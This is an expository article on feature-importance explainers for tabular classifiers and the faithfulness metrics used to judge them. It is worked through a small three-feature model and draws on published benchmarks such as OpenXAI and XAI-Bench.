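# Faithfulness and diversity metrics for feature-importance explainers on tabular classifiers

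## Tabular classifiers, feature-importance explainers and what faithfulness asks

A tabular classifier is a model that assigns a row of a table to a class. The row might describe a loan applicant, with columns for income, age and existing debt, and the classes might be "will repay" and "will default". Most classifiers output a probability for each class and predict the most likely one. Some are simple enough to understand from their formula. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each column by a fixed coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Random forests (which pool the predictions of many decision trees) and neural networks combine the columns in ways too complex for a person to follow from the formula.

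A feature-importance explainer is a method for explaining a model's prediction for one row of a table. It returns an importance vector, which has one number per column, or "feature". The size of each number represents how much that feature mattered to the prediction, and the sign represents whether it pushed towards or away from the predicted class. The vector applies only to that prediction, so a feature can matter a great deal for one row and hardly at all for the next. It describes how the model made the prediction, not whether the prediction is correct, so a wrong prediction can have a good explanation.

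An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model behaves. Researchers have proposed many faithfulness metrics, which are formulas that score the quality of an explanation or an explainer. These metrics sometimes contradict one another, and the reason is easier to see in a model small enough to check by hand.

### The worked model

The model has three features and this formula:

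Log-odds = −2 + 2·x1 + x2

Log-odds are a rescaled probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), where 0 corresponds to 50% and positive values to higher probabilities. Each feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the table, and x1 and x2 are independent. The third feature, x3, does not appear in the formula, but it equals x1 in every row. Real tables often contain near-copies, such as weight in kilograms and body mass index.

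The row to explain is (0.5, 3, 0.5). Its log-odds are −2 + 1 + 3 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.881. An average row, (0, 0, 0), has log-odds of −2 and a probability of 0.119.

### Four ways to produce an importance vector

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which generates many altered versions of a row and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model, the "surrogate", to the outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original row. The surrogate's coefficients are the importance vector. The weight is usually exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original row and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A model too complicated for a linear fit overall may still be nearly linear close to one row. When it isn't, the surrogate can fit poorly. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues,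 2025) lists poor surrogate fit among the method's known problems, along with explanations that change between runs because the samples are random. On the worked model's log-odds, LIME with small numerical changes to the features recovers the model's coefficients, (2, 1, 0). If the surrogate's inputs are instead on/off switches, where "off" replaces a feature with 0, the same procedure gives (1, 3, 0).

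SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the features are the players and the model output is the payoff. Reveal the features one at a time, record how far the output moves when each arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. For feature i out of d features this comes to

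φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of other features and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The values add up to the gap between this prediction and the output with no features known. Exact computation needs 2^d values of v, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put out of reach in general beyond about 20 features. Kernel SHAP gets round this by sampling sets of features and fitting a linear surrogate, much as LIME does. Its weights differ: a set with s features present gets (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)], where C(d, s) counts the sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and every set included, the regression returns exactly the Shapley values. For a linear model with independent features the whole calculation collapses to coefficient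 × (value − mean). Kernel SHAP normally fills in absent features as though they were independent, so on the worked model it gives (1, 3, 0).

Feature ablation is the simplest of the four. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as removing or replacing individual features and measuring how much the output changes. In the worked row, setting x1 to 0 lowers the log-odds by 1, setting x2 to 0 lowers them by 3, and changing x3 has no effect. The corresponding drops in probability are 0.150, 0.612 and 0. Ablation takes one extra query per feature, but it misstates importance when features interact. If a model's output is x1 × x2 and both features equal 1, setting either to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. Ablation therefore gives each feature an importance of 1, which adds up to twice the output,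 whereas SHAP gives each 0.5.

Integrated gradients needs a model with slopes, so it suits neural networks and not decision trees. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes, and the simplest explainer of all, usually called "Gradients", just reports it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed where that goes wrong. If the output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at 2 is zero, even though the feature accounts for the entire rise. Their remedy is to move in a straight line from a reference row x′ to the actual row x and accumulate the gradient on the way:

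IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

These values also add up to the difference between the two outputs. With the all-zero row as the reference point, integrated gradients gives (1, 3, 0) on the worked model's log-odds and (0.190, 0.571, 0) on its probabilities. The split on probabilities differs slightly from ablation's, although both methods used the same model, row and reference point.

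### Why the choice of baseline matters

Three of these methods, and LIME in its on/off form, need a stand-in value, called the baseline, for a feature that is "removed". Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For photographs, they suggest an all-black image as the baseline. Tables have no obvious equivalent. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a categorical feature coded 0, 1, 2 or 3, where 0 is one of the categories, so a zero baseline makes the resulting importances meaningless.

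In the worked model the baseline is 0, which is also the mean. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends a baseline on the model's decision boundary, where the probability is exactly 50%. The row (1, 0, 1) lies on that boundary. Measured from it, x1 has gone down by 0.5, and the contributions become (−1, 3, 0). The contribution of x1 has changed from positive to negative, although the model and the prediction are the same. Both results are valid because x1 = 0.5 is high compared with the average row and low compared with the borderline one. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product model x1 × x2 at (1, 1), where integrated gradients gives (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0).

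Some baselines seem worse than others on real tabular data. Haug and colleagues ran four explainers with six kinds of baseline on five tabular datasets, replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how far the classifier's accuracy score fell. Baselines drawn uniformly from each feature's range, or taken from the most distant row in the data, often did little or no better than a random baseline. Averages over training rows generally did well, but no baseline was best in every case. The test also has to replace the features it removes, so it isn't a neutral way to compare replacement values.

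### Three candidate explanations

The rest of the analysis keeps returning to three importance vectors for the row (0.5, 3, 0.5).

| Explanation | x1 | x2 | x3 | What the numbers are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | The model's coefficients |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | Contributions to the log-odds relative to the baseline |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | The coefficients, with x1's credit moved to its copy |

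A gives the rate at which the log-odds would change if each feature moved a little. B gives each feature's contribution to the change in log-odds from −2 to 2, and its entries add up to 4. They rank different features first because x1 has the larger coefficient and x2 has the more unusual value.

Although C looks like an error because x3 is not in the real model's formula, the formula −2 + x2 + 2·x3 gives the same output as the real model on every row of the table. Someone who sees only the rows and the predictions cannot tell which of the two is running, because their outputs differ only on rows where x1 and x3 have different values, and the table has no such rows.

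A respectable method also gives a copy some credit on purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two ways of computing v(S) in the SHAP formula. The "interventional" way fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the "observational" way uses what the known features reveal about them. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so interventional SHAP gave it no importance, but observational SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features the model does use. On the worked model, observational SHAP splits x1's contribution evenly with its copy and returns (0.5, 3, 0.5), whereas C gives the copy all of it.

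*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that some researchers welcome this behaviour because it can expose a model that relies on a proxy, as when a lender's model uses neighbourhood in place of race. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, though they favour the interventional version for most uses that aim to explain the model itself.

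### One diabetes prediction, four explanations

Disagreements of this kind are not confined to toy models. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, the paper that proposes the AXE metric, trained a neural network to predict diabetes on the Pima Indians dataset and ran four explainers on a single positive prediction. The patient was 37, with a glucose reading of 154 and a body mass index of 31.3. The charts, which Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, look like this in words:

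| Explainer | Features it marks as important |
| --- | --- |
| Gradients | Diabetes pedigree function (a family-history score) first, towards diabetic |
| SHAP | Glucose first, towards diabetic; body mass index away from it |
| LIME | Glucose and body mass index towards diabetic; insulin away from it |
| Integrated gradients | Glucose and body mass index towards diabetic; blood pressure away from it |

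A doctor who wants to know whether this patient's weight counted for or against the diagnosis gets opposite answers from SHAP and LIME.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They judged disagreement mainly by comparing the top features, their order and their signs. Almost nobody compared the raw numbers, because LIME produces coefficients and SHAP produces shares of an output. The researchers later showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

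The same team measured the disagreement directly. In one experiment, they compared six explainers on a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. Of the 15 pairs of explainers, 10 ranked the features in negatively correlated orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with twenty features.

The worked model helps explain one of their patterns. Gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the row, and integrated gradients agreed closely with gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Agreement between the two pairs was poor. On the worked model, Gradients and SmoothGrad return A, while the other two return B, so a good part of this split could come from the first pair measuring slopes and the second measuring contributions.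 That difference can't explain all the disagreement between methods, because SHAP and integrated gradients both measure contributions and still put opposite signs on the diabetes patient's body mass index.

### Why there is usually no answer key

For most models, there is no right answer to look up that would settle such a dispute. A neural network stores thousands or millions of weights, none of which is "the importance of glucose for this patient". Krishna and colleagues note that true importances are typically unavailable in real applications. Rawal and colleagues report that benchmark builders commonly use the coefficients of linear models as the right answer. The worked model shows the problem with this, because A and B are both correct readings of its formula even though the formula is completely known.

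People can't supply the correct explanations to grade against either. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need it.

Sundararajan and colleagues met a related difficulty when they tried to test explainers by experiment. If altering the top-ranked features produces an odd result, the explanation may be bad, the model may be behaving strangely, or the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. They found no test that could separate these possibilities, so they turned to axioms, general rules that any explainer should obey. Axioms rule out some explainers but can still leave more than one. For a model that outputs the smaller of x1 and x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a row of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the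 Shapley calculation gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

### What faithfulness is not

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible when it looks right, and they argue for keeping plausibility strictly apart from faithfulness. The two are easy to confuse when there is no answer key. In the diabetes case, the three explanations that feature glucose look better than the one led by family history because everybody knows that glucose is related to diabetes, but the network may not have learned this.

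An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would do better at their task, even though every explanation was false. Unfaithful explanations are most dangerous where the stakes are high. Their warning seems to imply that a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending is worse off than one who has no explanation.

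What they write is that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" when its faithfulness carries legal consequences.

Two other properties, stability and complexity, are also easy to confuse with faithfulness but are easier to measure. Stability, also called robustness, is how little an explanation changes when the row changes slightly. Pereira and colleagues measure it by making 20 small alterations to a row and averaging how far the importance vector moves. Complexity is how widely an explanation spreads importance across the features. They measure it with entropy, which is 0 when one feature has all the importance and reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of the number of features, when all features are equally important.

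An explainer that returned (1, 0, 0) for every row of every table would be perfectly stable and as simple as possible, but its explanations would not depend on the model. High stability can even count against an explanation, because when a model's behaviour changes sharply near some row, its explanations should change there too. The terms also overlap. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that what one paper calls robustness another may call stability or even fidelity, a word that other papers often use to mean faithfulness.

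Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation made of three or even thirty numbers simplifies the model and so loses information, and it is always possible to find a row where it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and kind of row. This has to be tested indirectly because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes of language models, nobody can observe the decision process directly. The paper adds that the available tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

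### Two families of metric

Faithfulness metrics test an explanation by comparing its importance vector with the model's known coefficients, with the change in output after a perturbation (a deliberate change to one or more features), or with how well the top-ranked features predict the model's outputs on real rows. People use these metrics to decide whether to rely on an explanation and which explainer to use with a given model.

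Some diversity metrics measure how much the rows that an explainer generates or returns differ from one another, which helps to show whether it has explored enough of the model's behaviour. Others measure how much explanations vary across a dataset, which helps to show whether an explainer is describing individual predictions or repeating one general account of the model. Rawal and colleagues set a similar requirement for faithfulness metrics, called "local contextualization", which says that a metric should not always give a better score to an explanation that stays the same when the row changes. In the worked model, A is the same vector for every row in the table, while B changes whenever x1 or x2 does.

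## The view that explanations should match a known correct answer

The most direct way to test an explanation is to compare it with the correct one. Most models don't have a known correct explanation, but researchers can choose a model that does. A decision tree's prediction depends only on the features it checks along the path to a leaf, and a logistic regression's prediction depends only on its coefficients and the row's values. If an explainer assigns high importance to a column that isn't in the model's formula, researchers can tell that it is wrong without running an experiment.

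A known correct answer also removes the doubt that Sundararajan and colleagues had about experiments, because a low score can only result from a flaw in the explanation. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) compare evaluating explanations without a known answer to evaluating a clustering algorithm without knowing the true clusters. They cite several studies of evaluation metrics, which concluded that many widely used ones are unreliable.

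### Six ways to mark an explanation

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is an open-source benchmark that scores explanations of logistic regressions by comparing them with the model's coefficients, which it treats as the correct answer. It uses six measures of agreement that Krishna and colleagues had devised for comparing one explainer with another. The last column of this table shows the scores for explanation B from the worked model, (1, 3, 0), compared with the coefficients, (2, 1, 0), using k = 2 for the measures that need a k.

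| Metric | What it measures | Score of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of the top-k features that the explanation and the key have in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top-k features that they have in common and in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top-k features that they have in common and with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed-rank agreement | Share of the top-k features that they have in common, in the same position and with the same sign | 0 |
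| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both put in the same order | 0.67 |

Explanation A consists of the coefficients, so it scores 1 on every metric. For B, feature agreement is 1 because B and the key have the same top two features, x1 and x2. Pairwise rank agreement is 2/3 because B orders one of the three pairs, x1 and x2, differently from the key.

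Feature agreement would have been 0 with k = 1, since the key ranks x1 first and B ranks x2 first. To avoid depending on one k, Agarwal and colleagues plot the first four scores against k and report the area under the curve.

They ran six explainers, plus one that assigns importances at random, on up to 1,000 test rows from each of eight datasets. One was HELOC, a table of 9,871 applications for home-equity credit with 23 features. These were the 2022 results for its logistic regression:

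| Explainer | Feature agreement | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.946 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.291 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.002 |

SHAP did little better than chance at finding the top features. On rank agreement it did worse than chance, with 0.029 against 0.046. (The random score suggests that the published areas cover only small values of k. A random ranking of 23 features shares k/23 of the top k with the key on average, which comes to 0.52 over every k but 0.15 over k from 1 to 6.)

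### Coefficients or contributions

The worked model suggests that SHAP scores low on HELOC mostly because it measures something other than coefficients. In that model, SHAP and gradient × input return the contributions (B), while Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME with small numerical changes return the coefficients (A). The HELOC scores split the explainers into the same two groups. Agarwal and colleagues instead present their results as a way to identify the limitations of explainers.

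Integrated gradients also returns contributions on a linear model, so its perfect score looks like an exception. The benchmark probably ran a version that omits the last step of the formula, which multiplies by the distance from the baseline. That version returns an average slope, which on a linear model is the coefficient.

Another possible key is coefficient times feature value, the amount that each feature adds to the log-odds. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that gradients are not a suitable key for methods that set out to divide up the output. On the worked row the two keys are:

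- coefficients: (2, 1, 0), which ranks x1 first
- coefficient × value: (2 × 0.5, 1 × 3, 0 × 0.5) = (1, 3, 0), which ranks x2 first

Under the second answer key, B gets perfect scores and A gets the scores that B had in the first table. So somebody has to decide before scoring whether "importance" means a rate of change or a share of the result.

The second answer key also requires choosing whether to compute a feature's contribution as coefficient × value or as coefficient × (value − mean). The two formulas agree in the worked model because its features have mean 0. In a table where the average age is 40, however, a 40-year-old's age contributes 40 times its coefficient under the first formula and nothing under the second.

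Explanation C, which moves x1's credit to its copy, scores poorly against both answer keys. Its rank correlation is −1 with the coefficients and −0.5 with the contributions. An answer key can therefore expose some bad explanations even when people disagree about which key is right.

### Keys from synthetic data

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, used exact Shapley values as the correct answer. In a real table, a researcher has to estimate the v(S) terms in the Shapley formula from rows that match the known feature values, and there may be hardly any such rows. Their library, XAI-Bench, instead generates artificial tables from distributions such as the multivariate normal, for which a standard formula gives the distribution of the unknown features, so the Shapley values are exact. An explainer's score is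 the Pearson correlation between its importance vector and these values.

One of the 2021 experiments used a neural network trained on a table whose features all had a correlation of 0.5 with one another. SHAPR, a version of SHAP for dependent features, scored 0.930, ordinary SHAP 0.810, LIME 0.711 and random importances 0.004. The explainer breakDown, which picks features greedily by their effect on the output, came last with −0.127, although it came first on one of the benchmark's four other metrics.

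SHAPR's win also depends on how the answer key is computed. XAI-Bench can compute v(S) observationally or interventionally. SHAPR estimates the observational version, which can credit a column that the model doesn't use. On the worked model, the observational key is (0.5, 3, 0.5). B correlates with it at 0.94, while A, which lists the model's real coefficients, and C, which credits a column missing from the formula, both score exactly 0. With the interventional key, (1, 3, 0), A scores 0.33 and C scores −0.33. Liu and colleagues recommend the interventional version for explaining why a model refused a loan, and the observational version for finding out which genes drive the response to a drug.

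Another way to get an answer key from synthetic data is to use the rule that produced the labels. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this is risky when features are correlated, because a model can learn a different rule that is just as accurate. For example, a new model trained on the worked table might learn −2 + x2 + 2·x3. For that model, C is right and A is wrong, but scoring them against the original formula would give the opposite result.

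Their remedy, a generator called SynthGauss, makes tables with independent features in well-separated clusters, each with its own set of relevant features. They prove that the most accurate possible model of such a table uses the features in the answer key. A trained network may be less accurate than that, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the problem by pairing each synthetic dataset with a handcrafted model, so nobody has to guess what a trained model learned.

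### Keys from logic and from additive models

In 2020, Tritscher and colleagues used logical formulas with so few true-or-false inputs that a researcher can check every possible row. They counted an input as relevant if flipping it would flip the part of the formula it belongs to. By this rule, only the False is relevant in "True AND False", and neither input is relevant in "True OR True" because flipping either one changes nothing.

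In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) object that both inputs matter in "True OR True". They replace the rule with each input's "degree of responsibility", 1/(m + 1), where m is the smallest number of other inputs that must flip before that input becomes decisive. Each input of "True OR True" gets 1/2. Each input of "False OR False" gets 1, because flipping either one changes the result.

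The developers of the explainer B-ReX generated ten random Boolean formulas of each size from 3 to 10 variables, trained a network to reproduce each one perfectly, and explained its output for every possible input. They scored each explainer by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its distribution of importance and the correct one, which is 0 when the two are identical. On the ten-variable formulas that could include NOT and exclusive OR, B-ReX scored 0.072, integrated gradients 0.105, a sampling estimate of Shapley values 0.269 and Kernel SHAP 0.303.

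B-ReX had an advantage because its inventors designed it to approximate responsibility. An exact Shapley calculation can lose marks on this test. Take "x1 OR (x2 AND x3)" with all three inputs true. Each input has a responsibility of 1/2, so all three rank equally in the answer key. Measured from an all-false baseline, the Shapley values are 2/3 for x1 and 1/6 for each of the others, because x1 can make the formula true alone, while x2 and x3 can do so only together.

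Additive models provide known correct answers for less artificial problems. These models have the form f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each term depends on only one feature but can be any curve, or even a small neural network. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues used the value of each term as the correct importance of its feature. Their model ranked search results instead of classifying rows, but its 100 numerical features make the task similar. For 20 queries, they explained the documents that the model had placed second and tenth. New variants of LIME that sampled rows differently beat standard LIME and Kernel SHAP in most cases, though no variant won every time.

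Even for an additive model, the correct answer isn't unique. Adding 5 to one term and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction unchanged but alters two of the "true" importances. The worked model is additive, and its constant of −2 could belong to either feature. If it belongs to x1, the terms are 2·x1 − 2 and x2, and the importances on the worked row are (−1, 3, 0). Integrated gradients gave the same importances with a baseline on the decision boundary, so choosing where to put the constant raises the same problem as choosing a baseline. The model doesn't determine where the constant goes, but researchers can fix it by convention, for instance by making every term average zero over the table.

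### One key for every row

Rawal and colleagues have two objections to treating a model's coefficients as the correct explanation. The first is that the coefficients are the same for every row, so an explainer scores well by returning the same explanation every time, which violates their requirement of local contextualization.

In the worked model, an explainer that reports contributions returns (1, 3, 0) for the row (0.5, 3, 0.5) and (6, 0.5, 0) for the row (3, 0.5, 3). Scored against the coefficients with k = 1, it gets 0 on the first row and 1 on the second, although it did the same calculation correctly both times.

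Whether the correct answer should be the same for every row depends on the question. If a bank wants to know how fast a linear model's log-odds change with each feature, the correct answer is the same for every row, and an explainer that varied its answer would be wrong. The objection to using one answer for every row is stronger when a metric uses that answer to grade explanations of how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

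Their second objection is that the six metrics do not capture large differences between models. For a model with coefficients (0.7, 0.3), any explanation that gives both features positive importance, and more to the first, matches the key perfectly. The same explanation would also match perfectly for coefficients of (0.99, 0.01), where the second feature hardly matters, for (0.99, 0.98), where the two features are almost equal, and for (0.02, 0.01). In a 2026 follow-up, Rawal and colleagues apply the point to models that make similar predictions, such as one with coefficients (0.7, 0.3) and another with (0.5, 0.3). An auditor choosing between two such models wants explanations that show the difference, but these metrics do not reward an explainer for doing so.

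This objection seems right about the six metrics, but it doesn't apply to answer keys in general. The metrics don't capture the difference because they use only ranks and signs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a similarity score that also depends on sizes. It rescales both vectors to add up to 1, takes the smaller of the two entries for each feature, and adds these up. The explanation (0.7, 0.3) then scores 0.71 against (0.99, 0.01), 0.80 against (0.99, 0.98) and 0.97 against (0.02, 0.01). This score requires sizes to be comparable, and those of LIME and SHAP often are not.

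### Keys for each row and each model

A key can also change from row to row. In *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) took each row's key from its path through a decision tree. If the tree classifies a patient by checking glucose and then number of pregnancies, those two features are the key for that patient, and another patient may follow a different branch. They measured recall, the share of the key's features that the explanation includes, and precision, the share of the explanation's top features that are in the key. A path lists the features that the tree used but doesn't weight them, so this key can't be used to check whether an explanation ranks the right features well.

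Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compute the correct importance of each feature from the model itself. They restrict each feature to 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and define its correct importance as the amount the model's output falls when that feature drops by one step. Every combination of these values is a legitimate row, so lowering a feature never produces an off-manifold row. Because the correct importances come from the trained network's outputs, they stay valid even when the network has learned the wrong rule.

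They tested this on a network with three inputs, trained on about 4 million rows:

| Explainer | Similarity to the key |
| --- | --- |
| Gradients | 0.980 |
| LORE (a rule-based explainer) | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT (similar in aim to integrated gradients) | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

This answers both of Rawal and colleagues' objections, since the key depends on the row and on the model. It doesn't settle whether explanations should report coefficients or contributions. The change in output over a step of 0.01 is very nearly a slope, which is what Gradients reports. The bottom four explainers all measured change from a baseline of 0, including LIME, which ran here in a form that replaces features with 0. On the worked model's log-odds, a one-step key gives (0.02, 0.01, 0), which is A on a smaller scale, and B's similarity to it is 0.58. The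 low scores in the table are therefore about what one would expect from explainers that measured contributions correctly.

### From simple models to complex ones

Every answer key described so far needs a model simple enough to read or a table simple enough to control, but people mostly want explanations for more complex models and tables. Velmurugan and colleagues warn that high fidelity on a simple, transparent model does not imply high fidelity on a complex one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe synthetic tests as complementing evaluation on real applications rather than replacing it.

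The benchmarks contain evidence for this warning. When Liu and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the same synthetic table, SHAP and LIME performed about equally well on all of them, but the explainer MAPLE did much worse on the decision tree than on the other two. When Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues tested sampled Shapley values on ten-variable formulas, the divergence rose from 0.175 for formulas made of AND and OR to 0.269 for formulas that could also include NOT and exclusive OR. Both sets of formulas are far simpler than a typical credit model.

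Testing an explainer on a simple model is more informative when the explainer fails than when it succeeds. If users want to know which features a model uses, an explainer that credits a column that a three-feature formula doesn't use is unlikely to do better on a network with thousands of weights.

Velmurugan and colleagues first compare LIME and SHAP explanations with a decision tree's paths. They then use the tree to develop a second test that doesn't require a known correct answer. This test changes the features that an explanation ranks highly and measures how much the prediction changes. Finally, they apply it to complex models. Fidelity varied so much with the model, the explainer and the data that they could not say which explainer was better.

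## The view that importance values should predict changes in the model's output

A test that changes a row and runs the model again does not require knowing the correct importance values. If an explainer gives existing debt an importance of 3 and age an importance of 1, a natural interpretation is that removing debt changes the model's output three times as much as removing age. On this view, importance values are predictions about the model's output, and an explanation is faithful if those predictions are correct.

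The test works on both neural networks and logistic regressions. It doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about which features look sensible, and it uses the size of every importance value, while a top-k comparison uses only the names of the k highest-ranked features. It is also stricter than the adding-up rule that SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy. On the worked row, (0.5, 3, 0.5), the vectors (1, 3, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4) all add up to the required 4, but only (1, 3, 0) also gives the right change for each feature.

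A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists tests of this kind among the most influential in the field. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, group two of them, infidelity and faithfulness correlation, under "correspondence", because both require importances to predict or track changes in the output. They add that a reader can take an importance vector as a set of predictions, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out a few features. There are two incompatible ways to read the numbers as predictions.

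### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined the infidelity of an importance vector φ for a model f at a row x as

INFD = E[ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

where I is a random perturbation with one entry per feature. The calculation goes like this:

1. Draw a perturbation I and subtract it from the row.
2. Multiply each importance by the matching entry of I and add up the products. The total is the predicted fall in the output.
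3. Run the model on the changed row and record the actual fall.
4. Square the difference between the two, and average over many draws.

A score of 0 is perfect. Suppose I is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 0.01 for each feature of the worked model. The actual fall in log-odds is 2·I₁ + I₂. Explanation A, the coefficients (2, 1, 0), predicts exactly that and scores 0. Explanation B, the contributions (1, 3, 0), predicts I₁ + 3·I₂. Its error is −I₁ + 2·I₂, so its score, the average squared error, is 0.01 × (1 + 4) = 0.05. Explanation C, which moves x1's credit to its copy, x3, scores 0.08. It would also score 0 if the noise kept x1 and x3 equal, as they are in every row of the table.

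Ancona and colleagues had earlier set groups of features to 0 and correlated the fall in output with the sum of those features' importances. Yeh and colleagues wanted to allow any perturbation, and they replaced the correlation with squared error, partly because squared error is easier to optimise.

An infidelity score means little unless the reader knows which perturbation was chosen. B's score is five times the variance of the noise, so noise with variance 1 would raise it from 0.05 to 5. BEExAI's *Metrics*, a documentation page for a benchmark of explainers on tabular data, sets the standard deviation of the noise to the average distance between pairs of rows. In a table with 23 standardised columns, this can approach 6.8 times the standard deviation of each column, which is a very large change to a feature such as income.

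If the model is curved, the size of the perturbation also affects which explanation does well. The slopes of the worked model's probability at this row are (0.210, 0.105, 0). They accurately predict the effect of small changes in the features, but for a change in x2 from 3 to 0 they predict a fall of 0.315, and the actual fall is 0.612.

### Faithfulness correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, went back to correlation. Their metric fixes a number of features, draws sets S of that size, and replaces the features in each set with baseline values. The score is the correlation, across the sets, between two quantities:

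- the sum of the importances of the features in S
- f(x) − f(x with the features in S at the baseline)

The best possible score is 1. Setting one feature at a time to a baseline of 0 lowers the worked model's log-odds by 1, 3 and 0. These values match B's importances, so B scores 1. A scores 0.33 and C scores −0.33.

Infidelity therefore ranks A above B, and faithfulness correlation gives the opposite order. The model's formula is known, and neither calculation has sampling error.

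The baseline matters as much for the metric as it does for explainers. Bhatt and colleagues mention several candidates, including the mean of the training data and a baseline learned with a generative model. If the metric used the row on the decision boundary, (1, 0, 1), as its baseline, the falls would be −1, 3 and 0, and B's score would drop to 0.84, even though B still correctly describes the contributions relative to the mean.

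In practice, the score is an estimate based on a sample of the possible feature sets. BEExAI draws 20 sets, each containing 20% of the features. A table with 23 columns has 8,855 possible sets of four. With only 20 draws, an explanation unrelated to the model would often score 0.2 or −0.2 on a single row by chance, so the metric is more useful as an average over many rows than for judging a single row.

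### Slopes and shares

A still has the lower infidelity when the perturbations are the same three feature removals used in the correlation example, so the small noise in the infidelity example does not explain the reversal. Removing x2 means subtracting 3 from it. B's importance for x2 is also 3, and infidelity multiplies the two, giving a predicted fall of 9 when the actual fall is 3. Averaged over the three removals, infidelity is 12.08 for B and 0 for A.

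Infidelity multiplies each importance by the size of the change, which is correct when importances are slopes. Faithfulness correlation sums the importances without this multiplication, so it suits importances that are shares of a difference from the baseline.

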